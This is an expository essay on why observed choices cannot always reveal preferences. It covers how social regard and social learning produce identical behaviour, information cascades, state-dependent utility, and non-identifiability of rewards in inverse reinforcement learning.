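# Why preferences cannot always be identified from observed choices: caring about others versus learning from them

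## What does it mean to identify a preference from choices?

Economists, psychologists and, more recently, builders of AI systems try to infer what people want from what they choose. But a choice depends on beliefs as well as wants, because a person picks the option that looks best given what she thinks it will bring. Different wants, combined with different beliefs, can lead to the same choices, in which case the choices alone are not enough to determine what the person prefers. Economists call this an identification problem. The problem is especially difficult when people follow one another, since they may do so out of care for others or to learn from them.

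An investor hears that a friend chose to buy an asset, and then buys it herself. One explanation is social regard, meaning that her utility depends directly on what others receive, do or think. She might like to own what her friend owns, or hate to be left behind if the asset does well. The other explanation is pure learning, meaning that information, including other people's choices, changes her behaviour only by changing her beliefs. Her friend presumably had some reason to buy, so the asset is probably better than she had thought. Both may operate at once. In *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014) found both effects when they staged this situation with clients of a Brazilian brokerage.

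Friends also tend to be alike, so she might have bought the asset anyway. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) treats this resemblance as a fundamental obstacle to measuring social learning outside the laboratory. The resemblance makes it hard to tell whether her friend influenced her at all. Even if we knew that she would not have bought without the news, we still would not know why it changed her decision.

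### Preferences, beliefs and revealed preference

A preference is a comparison. *Preferences* (Freese 2008) points out that a person can prefer one thing to another while desiring neither. Utility is a numerical scale for preferences, with higher numbers for whatever the person ranks higher. A belief, in this literature, is usually a probability that the person attaches to something uncertain. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the person gives it. In the standard economic model, people choose the option with the highest expected utility.

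Suppose the asset either gains or loses 100 dollars, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility to the investor. Before the news, she puts the chance of a gain at 45 percent. The expected utility of buying is then 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100 = −10, so she keeps her money. If she learns from her friend's choice, her estimate might rise to 60 percent, and the expected utility becomes 0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 100 = 20. If she instead learns nothing from the choice and gets 30 units of utility from owning what her friend owns, the expected utility is −10 + 30 = 20, so she buys in either case.

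Revealed preference theory formalises the idea that choices show what people want. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility, which was widely thought unmeasurable, and to work from observable choices alone. Later economists instead gave the theory tools for estimating utility. They showed that sufficiently consistent choices look just like those of someone maximising a utility function, and how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices.

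These tools work well on the problem Samuelson designed them for. As Beck notes, models of consumer choice usually assume that shoppers have all the relevant information about the goods, so their beliefs are correct and only their preferences need to be inferred. Without that assumption, the inference can be badly wrong. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi will probably mispredict Sam's next meal.

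A betting example in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) shows that the preference we can infer from a choice depends on the chooser's beliefs. A woman has watched a fair coin land heads six times. She can receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, or the reverse, and she chooses the first. If she thinks tails is "due" and has a 55 percent chance, she has chosen what she believes is the better chance of blueberries, so she must prefer them. If she instead thinks heads is on a streak and tails has a 45 percent chance, the same choice means she prefers huckleberries. An observer who knows nothing about her beliefs therefore can't infer from her choice which berry she prefers.

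Even if we know her belief, the inference also requires assuming that she does not care about the coin itself. Köszegi and Rabin think this assumption is hardly worth doubting, and that seems right for coins. The corresponding assumption about the investor would be that she does not care about her friend, but whether she does is the question in dispute.

Some economists and philosophers think a preference is just a pattern in choices. On this view, the investor prefers the asset when her friend has chosen it, and there is nothing further to identify. The view is attractive because it shortens the inference from choices, the main evidence economists have, to preferences. Beck answers that a more secure inference is of little use if it does not support predictions about new choices, and such predictions often depend on having the person's beliefs right. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference,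 belief, and game theory*, had already argued for abandoning the notion of revealed preference.

The investor's case favours the critics. Suppose her friend had placed his order but the sale had fallen through. Would she still buy? Answering requires a counterfactual prediction, which says what she would choose in an environment not yet observed. Her environment consists of the options, information, payoffs and audience she faces. A defender of the pattern view can count her hypothetical choice as part of the pattern, but nobody has observed that choice, and the two explanations make different predictions about it.

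### Observational equivalence and identification

Two models are observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) write the condition as F(y, θ₀) = F(y, θ*) for almost all y, where y is the data, θ₀ and θ* are two settings of the model's parameters, and F is the resulting distribution of the data. If a learning model and a regard model both put the chance of a purchase at 0.3 without the news and 0.6 with it, purchase records from those two situations cannot distinguish the models.

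A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would fix its value. Suppose an observer could offer the investor the asset at any price, and found that she had to be paid at least 10 dollars to take it before the news but would pay up to 20 dollars for it afterwards. These choices identify the total effect of the news, 30 dollars, but not the share that comes from social regard. Under Dufour and Hsiao's rule, a function of the parameters is identifiable if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent cases. The sum of the learning and regard effects is the same in all such cases, but the size of each effect can differ between them.

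A quantity is partially identified if the data only narrow it to a set. If the news cannot have lowered either the investor's opinion of the asset or her pleasure in owning it, then regard accounts for between 0 and 30 dollars. The lower limit of 0 depends on that assumption, because she may dislike owning what her friend owns and have bought only because his choice impressed her so much. If we also assume that the news could not have raised her estimate of the chance of a gain above 55 percent, then learning contributed at most 20 dollars and regard at least 10. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting with what the data establish under as few assumptions as possible, then reporting how far each added assumption shrinks the set, which lets readers see which part of the conclusion came from evidence.

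Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve this problem. With 100 observed investors, a purchase rate of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 investors about half a point. The larger sample gives a sharper estimate of how much the news matters, but it doesn't help separate learning from regard. Lewbel's *The Identification Zoo* (2018) puts identification logically before estimation. Identification concerns what one could learn from unlimited data of a given type, while estimation concerns what one can learn from the sample at hand. Lewbel's history of the subject includes an early case from 1915, when Philip Wright realised that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve. Demand had been shifting, so the recorded prices and quantities traced out supply, as another decade of the same records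 would have done.

In the opposite case, unlimited choices would identify the preference, but a finite number may mislead. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) gives the example of a subject who always prefers larger numbers and compares pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. An experimenter who saw every such comparison, and assumed that the preference had no sudden jumps, could recover it completely. Yet after any finite number of answers, some preference that fits them all still ranks 0 above 1. More observations help here, given suitable assumptions about what preferences look like. They do not help with the investor, whose case requires a different kind of evidence. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000) reached much the same conclusion about research on social influence in general, and called for controlled experiments and for data on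 people's own preferences and expectations.

### Normative and informational influence

Psychologists had made a similar distinction by 1955, when Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that researchers used "group influence" carelessly for several different things. They defined normative social influence as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another", meaning expectations that bring good feeling and solidarity when they are met. They defined informational social influence as "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality".

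They added that the two commonly occur together, but they also described each without the other. A person can voice an opinion she disbelieves because the people around her hold it, or accept an opponent's view as evidence without wishing to agree with him. Their neatest example involves only one person. Someone who judges one of two lines to be longer may well change her mind if a measuring instrument she trusts completely shows that the other is longer, even though she has no one to please.

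Their experiment adapted Solomon Asch's line-matching task, in which a student says which of three lines equals a given one after hearing other participants agree on an obviously wrong answer. Each student faced a wrong majority 24 times over two series. Students who sat face to face with the others, all of them confederates of the experimenters, gave the majority's wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students behind partitions, who saw the others' supposed answers only as lights on a panel, did so 5.92 times. In a third condition, students also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters told them that they formed a group and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students gave the majority's wrong answer 12.47 times on average.

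Deutsch and Gerard attribute the last result to normative influence, assuming that group members had no more reason than the others to trust what they saw. That assumption is open to question, because a student might suppose that people competing for a prize look harder at the lines. Their answers would then be better evidence, and learning alone would also predict more following. The questionnaires suggest that this is not the whole explanation, since seven of the fifteen students in the group condition spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the others, and none did in the comparison condition. The figure of 5.92 also does not measure informational influence alone, because many students had not realised that nobody could trace their answers to them.

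### The same distinction under other names

Economists who study peers mostly speak of social learning and social utility. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) gives a fairly pure case of social learning, in which patients who are offered a kidney that somebody else has refused infer that it is of low quality. Concern for the stranger who refused it seems to add nothing to this explanation. For social utility, Brock and Durlauf (1995), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, include a desire to conform to others' behaviour directly in utility, and *Dynamic Linear Economies with Social Interactions* (2019) does the same for conformity to a reference group. In experiments on sharing and fairness, the usual terms are instead self-regarding and other-regarding motives, which *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses for trade-offs between one's own payoff and somebody else's.

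The terms overlap without matching exactly.

| Term | Field | Nearest explanation | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social utility | Economics of peer effects (Bursztyn and colleagues) | Social regard | Also covers competition for scarce goods, which requires no concern for the peer |
| Preference for conformity | Economics of social interactions (Brock and Durlauf) | Social regard | Covers the wish to match others, and leaves out concern for their payoffs |
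| Other-regarding preference | Experimental economics (*Inferring Hidden Motives*) | Social regard | Usually concerns payoffs only |
| Normative influence | Social psychology (Deutsch and Gerard) | Social regard | Concerns expectations, including those a person has of herself |
| Social learning | Economics of peer effects (Bursztyn and colleagues) | Pure learning | Covers learning from other people only |
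| Informational influence | Social psychology (Deutsch and Gerard) | Pure learning | Close match |
| Payoff-based learning | Experiments on cooperation | Pure learning | The evidence is what one's own earlier choices earned |

"Conformity" refers to a taste in the economic models above, but in psychology it refers to the behaviour, whatever its cause. For example, the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* describes conformity due to informational influence, which normally ends in a real change of opinion. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* describes social learning as "predominantly conformist" in tasks with a correct answer. A report that people conformed is therefore not enough to establish whether they cared about the others or learned from them.

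The investor's social regard could take several forms. She may care about her friend's payoff, though not necessarily out of kindness. If she minds being poorer than her friends, she has a reason to hold whatever they hold, so that she gains when they do. Economists call this "keeping up with the Joneses." She may care about matching her friend, and enjoy owning the same asset because they can follow the news and track its returns together. Or she may care about her friend's opinion and buy so she doesn't look timid, much as a student in Asch's experiment might agree with the majority to avoid ridicule.

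Changes in her situation affect these motives differently. If the friend's order fails, he has no returns to keep up with and no asset to match, but he may still think less of her for not buying. If she can buy in secret, concern for his opinion gives her no reason to buy, but any worry about falling behind him is as strong as before.

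## How can the two explanations predict exactly the same choices?

Suppose that instead of deciding whether to buy, the investor must commit to a figure for what a share will be worth in a year, and she loses more the further her figure is from the true value. Her own research points to 10 dollars. Her friend, working alone, has already committed to 16, and she names 12. She may have moved up by 2 dollars because his figure is evidence about the share's value, or because she doesn't like to be far from him. Her figure shows how far she moved, which a purchase would not, but it still doesn't show why.

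### A learner and a matcher

The first case is a pure learner, whose research gives her a signal, s, equal to the true value plus a random error. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, and hers has precision τₛ. Her friend also had a signal, with precision τₓ and an error unrelated to hers. He had no other information, so his best choice, x, was to name his signal, and x therefore reveals it.

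Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that before doing her research she thought no value more likely than any other (a flat prior). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then makes the most probable value v the one that minimises τₛ(s − v)² + τₓ(x − v)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = (τₛ·s + τₓ·x) / (τₛ + τₓ).

This average weights each signal in proportion to its precision, and it is also the mean of her revised beliefs. If her loss is the square of her error, she should name that mean, because any other figure adds the square of its distance from the mean to her expected loss. So a = v. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) uses the same formula for people who combine a private signal with a public one. If the investor's signal is twice as precise as her friend's, with τₛ = 2 and τₓ =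 1, she names (2 × 10 + 1 × 16) / 3 = 12.

Now take a matcher, who thinks her friend's figure is worthless as evidence but likes to be near it. Her best estimate stays at 10. She chooses a to minimise

(a − s)² + λ(a − x)²,

where λ, the regard weight, is how much she cares about being close to her friend relative to being right. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = (s + λx) / (1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, she names (10 + 8) / 1.5 = 12.

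Dividing the top and bottom of the learner's formula by τₛ turns it into the matcher's formula, with τₓ/τₛ in place of λ. The two therefore agree for any signals whenever λ = τₓ/τₛ. If the investor's research had pointed to 20 dollars and her friend had named 5, both the learner and the matcher would have named 15. An observer could record her signal, her friend's figure and her own figure any number of times, and the records would be the same for a learner and a matcher. Most researchers observe even less, since they rarely know what a person thought before she heard from her friend.

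The learner and the matcher still have different reasons for naming 12. The learner believes it is the best available estimate, while the matcher believes the share is worth 10 and knowingly overstates it by 2 dollars to stay near her friend.

### When both motives operate

Many people who follow a friend presumably both learn from the friend's choice and want to be near it. Let k, the informational weight, be the weight on her friend's choice in the investor's best estimate, so that the estimate is m = (1 − k)s + kx. For the learner above, k = τₓ/(τₛ + τₓ) = 1/3. If she also wants to be near her friend, she minimises (a − m)² + λ(a − x)² and names a = (m + λx) / (1 + λ).

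An observer sees only the total weight on her friend's choice, w. The easiest way to see what goes into it is to follow the weight that remains on her own signal:

1 − w = (1 − k) / (1 + λ).

Learning reduces the weight on the investor's own signal from 1 to 1 − k, and regard then divides that weight by 1 + λ. The observed weight is therefore (1 − k)/(1 + λ), which different combinations of k and λ can produce. For example, the following investors all have an observed weight of 1/3, a signal of 10 and a friend who named 16.

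| Informational weight k | Regard weight λ | Her best estimate | The figure she names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 13 | 12 |

The investor in the last row thinks her friend is as well informed as she is, which by itself would lead her to choose 13. But she also prefers her choice to differ from his, so she chooses a lower figure, closer to her own signal.

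All the pairs that fit w = 1/3 lie on the line k = 1/3 − (2/3)λ. With more observations of the same kind, we could estimate the line precisely but not her position on it. If we assume that neither weight is negative, λ is partially identified, because it must be between 0 and 0.5. In general, the upper limit under this assumption is w/(1 − w). If w is small, such as 0.05, regard and learning must both be weak, but if w is 0.8, λ could be anything from 0 to 4.

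An observer who knew the precision of both signals could work out k and then solve for λ, but only if he were sure that the investor also knew the precisions and weighed the signals correctly. Suppose she has no social regard and her friend's signal deserves a weight of 0.2, but she overrates him and gives it 1/3. The observer would wrongly calculate that λ = 0.2.

The same mixture arises when a whole population is involved. In Morris and Shin's model, everyone sees a private signal of precision β and a public signal of precision α, and wants to be close both to the truth and to what others do. A number r between 0 and 1 gives the weight on being close to others. If people cared only about the truth, they would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium they actually give it

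α / (α + β(1 − r)).

People who want to match others give the public signal extra weight because everyone else has seen it too, so it helps predict what others will do. They act as if the precision of their private signals had been multiplied by 1 − r. With α = 1, β = 4 and r = 0.5, they give the public signal a weight of 1/3, although learning alone would give it only 1/5. A population with α = 1, β = 2 and no wish to match anybody also gives it 1/3. Morris and Shin call the extra weight an overreaction, and stress that it requires no irrationality. They can identify it as an overreaction because they specified r in their model. Someone who saw only how people responded to the two signals, and did not know how precise the private signals were, could equally conclude that the private signals were imprecise.

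### The same averages in theories of learning and of conformity

Theorists have derived these weighted averages both from caring about others and from learning from them. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), people try to estimate a quantity that keeps changing, and Bayesian updating leads each of them to average their neighbours' estimates with a private signal. The result resembles DeGroot's well-known 1974 model, in which people form opinions by averaging the opinions of those around them. Critics had complained that DeGroot's model lacked proper foundations. Learning can provide one, without assuming that people want to agree with their neighbours.

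Linear social-interaction models start from a wish to conform. Blume, Brock and colleagues (2013), in *Linear Social Interactions Models*, illustrate theirs with students deciding how hard to work. The effort that a student would choose if she ignored social pressure depends on her own characteristics, and on those of other students, since well-off families may donate supplies or time to the whole class. She also loses utility in proportion to the squared distance between her effort and her friends' average, with a parameter φ measuring how much this matters to her. Her best choice is then

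effort = (effort without social pressure + φ × friends' expected average effort) / (1 + φ).

This is the matcher's formula with φ in place of λ. If φ is 0.5, her friends' effort gets a weight of 1/3.

φ is hard to measure in these models because friends tend to be alike anyway, and a student may also respond to her friends' families. In the best-known version, which the economist Charles Manski studied in 1993, each student responds equally to the averages of a whole group. Blume and colleagues show that researchers who don't already know who influences whom can estimate the combined effect of a student's own and other students' characteristics, but can't separate the two effects or estimate φ. If researchers know the network and have data on individual students, they can usually recover all three. Blume and colleagues describe their message as "fundamentally optimistic", which seems fair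 for the question they study.

But φ measures the wish to conform only if we already know that conformity drives the students. Blume and colleagues also consider students who have no wish to match anyone, but who benefit more from their own work when their friends work hard. Economists call this a complementarity. In that model the weight on friends' effort is φ itself rather than φ/(1 + φ), so a weight of 1/3 could mean either φ = 0.5 with conformity or φ = 1/3 with complementarity. The other parameters can adjust so that both models predict the same choices. Blume and colleagues conclude that we cannot distinguish the two models from data on characteristics and choices without further assumptions, and they proceed with the conformity version.

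Neither version includes learning, because the students choose simultaneously and can't see each other's choices first. In a real school, they can often see how hard their friends have been working. A student might take this as a sign of how much the course rewards effort, and so give her friends' effort a weight of 1/3 when choosing her own. A researcher who fitted the conformity model to her behaviour would then report φ = 0.5, even though she doesn't care about fitting in.

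### A yes-or-no purchase

The equivalence is even simpler when the investor only decides whether to buy the asset that gains or loses 100 dollars, with each dollar again worth one unit of utility. This time she at first thinks a gain and a loss are equally likely, so she is indifferent until she hears that her friend has bought it.

If the news raises a learner's estimate of the chance of a gain from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected utility of buying rises from 0 to 20. It rises by as much for a matcher whose estimate stays at 0.5 but who gets a bonus of 20 units from joining her friend. Each percentage point of probability has the same effect as a bonus of 2 units. An investor whose estimate rises to 0.55 and who gets a bonus of 10 therefore ends up in the same place. Any probability q and bonus b will do, provided that

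200(q − 0.5) + b = 20.

Real people do not always choose the option that offers them the most utility. Economists often allow for this with a logit model, in which a person is merely more likely to choose an option the more utility it offers. The probability of buying is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/σ)),

where U is the expected utility of buying minus that of not buying, and σ measures how noisy her choices are. With σ = 50, the news raises the probability of buying from 50 percent to about 60 percent. It does so for the learner, the matcher and everyone in between, because the formula contains only U, and U is 20 for all of them. Noise in fact makes matters a little worse. An investor with U = 10 and σ = 25 also buys about 60 percent of the time, so the purchase rate on its own doesn't even tell us that the news was worth 20 units.

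*Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* applies a logit model of this kind to an experiment in which 174 students chose between paintings and between answers to factual questions. For some choices, the students first saw what five others had picked. In the model, the utility of an option is the person's intrinsic liking for it, plus f times the logarithm of the share of people she expects to choose it, plus noise. Suppose she starts with no idea which painting is popular, which the model represents as one imaginary vote for each. She then sees four of the five others choose painting A, so she expects 5/7 of people to choose it. If she has no preference of her own and f is 1, she chooses A with probability 5/7, or about 71 percent. If f is 2, the probability is about 86 percent.

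The paper calls f a person's "social-learning strategy" and the term it belongs to "social utility", but these names make no difference to the formula. A student might have a high f because she thinks the majority has good judgement, or because she likes to share popular tastes. The experiment separates intrinsic liking from the influence of others well, because it predicts each student's liking from her earlier choices among related options, but it was not designed to divide that influence into learning from others and caring about them.

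One result suggests that f reflects more than learning about the options. In some sessions, an outside evaluator saw all six choices and picked one person to lose 10 euros. The designers expected this to make students follow the majority more, because people who choose alike share the risk of being picked. Conformity did dominate in these sessions. A student trying to avoid being picked has a reason to follow the majority even if its choices teach her nothing about the paintings.

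### Herding without a taste for company

The best-known theories of pure learning in yes-or-no choices date from 1992. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Adopting costs 1/2, and the benefit is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Each person gets a private signal that is right with probability p > 1/2. She also sees what everyone before her did, but not their signals.

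The first person follows her signal. If the second person's signal disagrees with the first person's choice, she has one piece of evidence each way and tosses a coin. If the first two people both adopt, the third knows that the first had a good signal and that the second probably did too, so she adopts even if her own signal is bad. Others therefore learn nothing about her signal from her choice, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after her. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, meaning that a person's action no longer depends on her private information.

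Cascades start quickly and are often wrong, even when nobody values conformity for its own sake. If the signals are barely better than coin tosses, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is still less than 0.1 percent. If each signal is right 70 percent of the time, the model gives about a 75 percent chance that the eventual cascade is the correct one. A long queue of people therefore does only slightly better than one person acting alone, although their combined signals would be nearly conclusive.

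A queue of matchers can behave in exactly the same way as a queue of learners. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that a learner in this model needs only one number from the past, d, which is the number of adoptions minus rejections. When d is 0, she follows her signal. When d is 1, she adopts if her signal is good and tosses a coin if it is bad. When d is 2 or more, she adopts regardless of her signal. The rule for negative values is the mirror image.

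Suppose p is 0.7 and matchers ignore whatever the earlier decisions might reveal. Without any concern for others, adopting is worth 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 to a matcher after a good signal and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 after a bad one. But matchers like making the same choice as others, which adds 0.2 × d to the value of adopting. When d is 0, a matcher follows her signal. When d is 1 and her signal is bad, adopting is worth −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, so she tosses a coin. When d is 2, she adopts even after a bad signal, because adopting is still worth 0.2. Her choices match the learner's at every value of d, so the two queues produce every possible sequence of decisions with the same probability. The same construction works for any p, with a bonus of p − 1/2 for each step in d.

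*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives an example in which a hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51 percent chance of being better, and each person also has a private signal about which is better, all of equal quality. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the 51 percent chance and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her signal, so her choice reveals nothing about it, and the third person faces the same decision as the second. All one hundred people choose A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

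A passer-by who saw one full restaurant and one empty one might well conclude that people like a crowd. Banerjee accepts that some things are more worthwhile when others do them too, and claims only that much herd behaviour can be explained without this effect.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch think a taste for conformity has trouble explaining why mass behaviour sometimes changes so fast. Unmarried couples living together, for example, were a scandal in the 1950s but hardly noticed in the 1980s. A taste for conformity should make a large crowd's behaviour harder to change. A cascade depends on the signals of a few early people, however long the queue becomes, so a little new public evidence can end it. This gives the learning explanation an advantage, but only when new evidence arrives. Until then, a queue of learners and a queue of matchers make the same choices.

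### What the equivalence assumes

Some of the assumptions behind the investor's formula are there only to keep it short. Suppose that before her research she expected a value of μ, with a precision of 1, instead of having a flat prior. The learner would then name (μ + 2s + x) / 4. A matcher with the same prior, who doesn't treat her friend's figure as evidence, has a best estimate of (μ + 2s) / 3, and she names the same figure as the learner if λ is 1/3. The errors can also be related. If the investor and her friend read some of the same reports, his figure adds less to what she knows, so the learner should give it less than the earlier weight of 1/3. A matcher with a smaller λ would still name exactly the same figure.

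The squared distance in the matcher's objective is a more serious assumption. Suppose she still wants to minimise her squared error, but each dollar between her figure and her friend's lowers her utility by the same 4 units. She then moves 2 dollars towards his figure, provided it is at least that far away. When he names 16 she names 12, as before. When he names 22 she still names 12, whereas the learner names (20 + 22) / 3 = 14. Enough observations in the same environment would distinguish this matcher from this learner.

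But they would not always separate regard from learning, because learners can differ too. An investor who thinks her friend is usually about right but sometimes wildly wrong will also give his figure less weight the further it is from hers. To rule out this explanation, an observer would have to know what she believes about her friend's errors. This is an example of a more general trade-off between beliefs and utilities.

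The derivation also assumes that the friend's figure reveals his signal. This is reasonable for someone who worked alone and could name any number. It fails in a cascade, where the third person's decision to adopt reveals nothing about her own signal. The 2021 survey explains that cascades usually don't form when people can adjust their actions continuously, because even a small change in a person's signal then changes her action. Banerjee's full model is an exception because, although people can choose any point on a line, only the exactly correct one has any payoff, so they have no reason to move slightly away from a choice that might be correct.

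The exact equivalence holds for one fixed environment. The condition λ = τₓ/τₛ equates a taste, λ, with the relative precision of two people's information, which can change while the taste stays the same. If the friend's signal became as precise as the investor's own, and the investor knew it, the learner would name 13, while a matcher with λ = 0.5 would still name 12.

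## Why do beliefs and preferences trade off in any model of choice?

When the investor buys an asset because her friend has bought it, she may think a gain is more likely, or she may get extra satisfaction from joining him. An observer could try to tell which by offering her other bets on the same asset, since a fixed amount of satisfaction would not grow with the stakes. But her regard for her friend may instead make the value of money to her depend on whether the asset rises. Suppose she minds being poorer than he is. He already owns the asset, so he will be richer if it rises, and an extra dollar will then matter more to her than if it falls.

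### Probability times utility

The learner cares only about money, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. She thinks the asset that gains or loses 100 dollars has a 60 percent chance of a gain, so buying it is worth 20 units to her, as before. A second investor thinks a gain and a loss are equally likely, but a dollar is worth 1.2 units to her if the asset rises and only 0.8 if it falls. Gaining 100 dollars raises her utility by 120 units and losing 100 dollars lowers it by 80, so buying is also worth 0.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 80 = 20 units to her.

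The two investors also agree on the value of every other bet on the asset. A contract that pays x dollars if the asset rises and y dollars if it falls is worth 0.6x + 0.4y to the first. To the second it is worth 0.5 × 1.2x + 0.5 × 0.8y, which is the same. Raising the stakes or offering more contracts therefore does not help tell the investors apart.

Economists call the second investor's utility state-dependent, because the value of a dollar to her depends on which state of the world occurs. If we divide a state's probability by some number and multiply all the utilities in that state by the same number, the products of probability and utility don't change, so the expected utility of every option stays the same. If the new probabilities don't add up to 1, we can rescale them all by the same factor without changing any choice. We can therefore infer these products from her bets, but not the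 probabilities and utilities separately.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic account of how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices, avoids the problem by treating an outcome as equally valuable in every state. This is a convention for representing preferences, since Savage's axioms require only that the person rank outcomes in the same order in every state. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather win $100 if she survives than if a coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer who followed Savage's convention would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than to die.

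An observer cannot tell from a person's choices whether Savage's convention is right. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) illustrates this with an example about dollars and yen. In a simplified version, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 150 in another, and a person is indifferent between getting a dollar in the first state and getting one in the second. If dollars are worth the same to her in both states, she must think the states are equally likely. If yen are worth the same to her in both, a dollar is worth one and a half times as much in the second state, so she must think the first state has a 60 percent chance. The observer can apply the convention to either currency, and will attribute a different belief to her in each case.

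Later theorists looked for evidence beyond ordinary bets. Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence which state occurs. How hard a homeowner works to prevent a fire depends on how much worse off a fire would leave him, which his bets about fires alone do not show. Edi Karni and his co-authors added hypothetical choices in which the theorist specifies the probabilities.

### Choices that affect the future

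Many choices also affect what a person will face later. Economists and computer scientists model such choices with a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in some state s and takes an action a. She receives a reward r(s,a), which serves as her utility, and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). She values a reward one step later at β times the same reward now, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. In machine learning, inferring the reward function r from her behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

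Suppose the investor decides every month whether to follow her friend's latest purchase. The state is whether they are on warm, neutral or cold terms. She gets 2 units of reward in each month they are on warm terms and none otherwise, and following him gives her no reward in itself. The chance of warm terms next month is 0.7 if she follows him and 0.2 if she doesn't, with neutral and cold terms equally likely in either case. These probabilities don't depend on the terms they are on now. Her discount factor is 0.9.

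The total value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and continuing to choose in the same way. If she chooses by the logit rule with a noise level of 1, the probability of action a in state s is

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)),

where V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of e^(Q(s,a)) over her actions.

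Economists usually attribute the noise in a person's choices to temporary influences that the observer cannot see. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning more often assume that the person values varied behaviour for its own sake. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts, suitably scaled, imply the same choice probabilities, so even the reason for the person's inconsistency cannot be identified from observed choices.

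Following her friend raises the chance of warm terms by 0.5, and warm terms are worth 2 units a month later. With a patience factor of 0.9, the advantage of following is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, so she follows him about 71 percent of the time. She would follow him equally often if warm terms were worth 4 units and she thought that following raised their chance by only 0.25. The advantage again depends on the product of probability and utility, now multiplied by patience. Someone half as patient who cared twice as much would also follow 71 percent of the time.

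Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a map from the discount factor, rewards and beliefs to behaviour, and ask whether an observer can recover those inputs from behaviour. Counting the unknowns suggests that the observer cannot. With unlimited data, the observer learns three numbers, which are how often the investor follows her friend when they are on warm, neutral and cold terms. Her reward function has six unknown values, one for each action in each state. Her beliefs add twelve, because each of the six combinations of state and action can lead to three states, and two of those probabilities determine the third. Including the discount factor, there are 19 unknowns and only three known numbers.

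Even if the observer knows her beliefs and her discount factor, there are six rewards to infer from three choice probabilities, which leaves three numbers free, one for each state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that these are the values V of the three states. Behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another overall, but not how much of that advantage is immediate and how much comes from the future.

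### Different rewards, same behaviour

We can write down all the rewards that fit. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the original reward by

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·Σ h(s′)p(s′|s,a) − h(s).

Machine-learning researchers call this reward shaping. At each step, it adds to the person's reward the discounted amount of h she can expect at the next step, and subtracts the amount of h in her current state. Over time these additions and subtractions cancel, except for the amount subtracted for her starting state, which she could not choose.

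The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the value of each state under the new reward is V(s) − h(s). The new value of an action is then

r(s,a) + β·Σ h(s′)p(s′|s,a) − h(s) + β·Σ p(s′|s,a)[V(s′) − h(s′)].

The two sums containing h cancel, which leaves Q(s,a) − h(s). Every action in state s loses the same amount, so the differences between actions don't change, and neither do the choice probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the sum of exponentials now gives V(s) − h(s), as we supposed. Kang's version of the proof also shows that this solution is unique. He credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues with the converse, that any two rewards that produce the same behaviour, given the same beliefs and discount factor, must differ by some h.

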